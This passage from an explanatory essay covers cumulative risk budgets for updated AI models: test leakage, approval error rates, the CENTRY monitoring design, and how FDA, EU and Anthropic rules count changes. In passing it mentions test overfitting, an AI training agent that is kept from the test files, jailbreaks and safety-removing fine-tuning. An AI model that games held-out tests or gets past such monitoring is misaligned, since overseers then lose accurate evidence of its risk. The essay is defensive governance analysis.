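Converting each entry to a share of its limit removes the difference in units, but averaging the shares can still hide an exceeded limit. The shares in July are 89% for test information, 83% for approvals, 113% for refusals and 85% for harmful answers. Their average is 93%, so a manager who saw only the average would think the company was within its limits and would skip the full evaluation.

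The accounts also respond to different remedies. With a single total, the company could appear to reduce its risk by buying 500 new requests.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, published in November, propose a budget that does add up risks. CENTRY is a design for a system that watches a deployed AI system and estimates how much risk comes from its datasets, its hardware and its models. All three risks are in the same unit, expected harm, so the sum at least has a meaning:

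$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}, \qquad B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}.$$

Here $R$ is the total risk, and each $B$ is the most risk allowed. CENTRY predicts what the AI system will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of the three risks. When an estimated risk is too high, CENTRY can restrict the data, computing power or models the system uses.

Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the sum is only approximate, because the components can interact. If the true risk is larger than the sum by an amount $e$, the budget must cover that too:

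$$R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)} + e \le B.$$

Suppose the total budget is 10 and the three estimates are 3, 1 and 4. The system seems to have 2 units to spare, but if interactions add 3, the true risk is 11. For the banking agent that became unsafe only after two updates, all of the risk came from the interaction. Banerjee and Raju also point out that unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another in the total, so CENTRY limits each component separately as well.

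It would be hard to set aside the right amount for $e$. CENTRY estimates the component risks indirectly from the system's inputs and outputs, with the help of a database of past cases whose causes investigators have some evidence for. Someone must also decide how to measure harm in each field of use. The guarantees of staying within budget depend on whether the estimates are well calibrated and the interventions work. CENTRY is therefore more suitable for finding the source of a problem than for justifying use of the remaining 2 units.

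### Who sees the scores, and which tests count

The test account is accurate only if the company knows who has seen what. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), has providers of the most capable models assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company could divide access to its record in a similar way:

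- The engineers who build candidates see the name of the winner and whether it passed the approval test.
- A separate test team sees every request, answer and score, and keeps the record. Its members don't design candidates while the test is in use.
- Internal auditors can see everything and check samples of the judge's verdicts.
- Senior management sees all four accounts and is the only body that can raise a limit.

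An AI agent that trains candidate models counts as an engineer, and its computer must not have access to the test files. The red team writes its own prompts, which never enter the held-out test, so it can share any failure with the engineers immediately.

Sometimes the test team will find an answer so dangerous that the engineers need to see the request that produced it. The team should show them the request and then retire the test, because the wording of even a few requests would use far more than 16 bits. A rule against sharing the request would protect the measurement but leave users exposed to a known danger.

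A failed approval test uses as much of the budget as a successful one, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The company treated an interrupted test the same way. In July, a server crashed after 1,100 of a test's 2,000 requests. By then, a manager had seen that the candidate had given 38 harmful answers. If the company could choose whether to count such tests, it could continue the promising ones and restart the others. It therefore recorded the 0.5% as spent and began again with fresh requests and another 0.5%.

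If a test crashes before anyone has seen results, the company can restart it without deducting more from the budget, much as a data holder can restore the privacy budget deducted for a program that released nothing. The candidate, the requests and the passing score must stay the same. Any answer still missing after the restart should count as harmful, because the crash may have depended on what the model was writing. A test based on e-values is easier to resume because the company can check the results and stop at any point.

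Each entry should also name the model version, the judge, the number of attempts per request and the date. If the company replaces the judge, it must score the January version again with the new judge before it records any further change.

### Copies, merges and resets

Suppose the company copies the model in June to make a version for law firms. The test account is tied to the test set rather than the model, so both teams draw on the same 16 bits if they use the same 500 requests. Uses of the two versions are also added together, because a harmful answer counts whichever version gives it.

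Both versions share the approval account's history up to June, by which time the company has spent 1.5%. If each version then goes through two more tests, adding 1% per version, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 1.5% + 1% + 1%, or 3.5%. Adding the two complete histories would give 5% because it would count the shared 1.5% twice. But giving the copy a new budget of 3%, without reporting the combined total, would let the company increase its total risk of error simply by making copies.

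A merge combines the weights of two models into one. The merged model needs a full evaluation before release, even if both parents have just had one. Averaging the parents' measured changes is not enough, because updates that are safe alone can be unsafe together. If the parents' teams learned 7.2 and 3.6 bits from the same test, the merged model can depend on all 10.8 bits. The parents' clean samples don't measure the merged model's failure rate, so the company has to draw a new clean sample.

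The reasons for a reset differ between accounts:

- The test account returns to zero only with new requests that nobody has used for training or selection. Rewording the old ones isn't enough, because a model fitted to the originals may also do well on the rewordings.
- The change account returns to zero after a full evaluation, but the company must also keep the change since January. In October, refusals are up only 0.4 points since July but 3.6 points since the start of the year. Without the longer comparison, a rise of just under three points could pass unnoticed after every evaluation.
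- The approval account never resets. A new year can bring a new budget of 3%, but the chance of at least one false acceptance over both years is then up to 6%. Going back to an older version doesn't restore anything either.
- The exposure account can start again with a new plan for the coming year. Harmful answers that users have already received stay in the old one.

Some events should cancel a favourable entry in the record rather than an unfavourable one. If a new jailbreak spreads online in November, for example, the company should replace the limit of 1,590 harmful answers with "unknown" until it has a new sample.

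### What current rules count

No regulator requires a record with these four accounts, but several existing rules require new checks after certain changes to a model. Under some of these rules, changes count cumulatively.

| Rule | What it counts | Cumulative? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Whether a change is on an agreed list | The list is not a running total |
| European Commission: 10²⁵ operations | Computation used to train a model | Yes |
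| European Commission: one third | Computation used to modify someone else's model | Unclear for repeated changes |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Time | No, the interval starts again |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | Speed of AI progress | No, it is a rate |

The idea that Feng and colleagues studied in 2019 has become official guidance in the United States. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices that use AI. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

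Such a plan controls which changes a manufacturer can make, and how. This can work well for a device with a narrow purpose, where the manufacturer can foresee most of the changes. But a list of permitted changes doesn't limit how much performance the device can lose over all of them, so the validation methods still have to guard against bio-creep.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the capabilities of the most advanced models if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up these operations. Developers must count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that isn't public, even if they discarded the data. If they merge models, they add the computation used to produce all the merged weights. They can leave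 out evaluations and red-teaming, which don't make the model more capable.

This is a running total that developers have to keep monitoring after release. It is approximate, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

A different threshold applies when someone modifies another company's model. The European Commission normally treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the most advanced class and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

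The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't settle whether repeated modifications add up. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model four times, each time with 10% of the original computation. The total is 40%, but no single modification comes close to a third. Orrick advises customers to keep a running total in case the Commission counts it. It also suggests that the original provider use its contracts to require prompt reports of any modification, which would help the provider track the copies it has licensed.

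The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company's own updates, because the Commission regards all further development by the original provider as part of the same model's life. If the model is in the most advanced class, the provider must assess its risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

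The amount of computation used is a poor substitute for measuring safety. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made a Llama model comply with most harmful requests, but would take far too little computation to trigger either threshold. A company could stay within the EU's limits for years even if every update needed a full evaluation under its own change account.

Developers also set their own triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy in force since July, requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February, they were due every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. A fixed schedule is easy to follow, but it gives no earlier warning when a company makes fifty changes in three months than when it makes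 two.

The policy also sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is a plausible main cause. A doubling means two years' worth of progress in one, so if a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective.

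The speed test isn't cumulative, so if progress stayed at its normal rate for ten years, the models would change enormously without ever triggering it. The test for replacing researchers doesn't need a running total because it compares the models with a fixed level of ability, which they can reach in any number of steps. The company's 6% standard for approvals has the same advantage.
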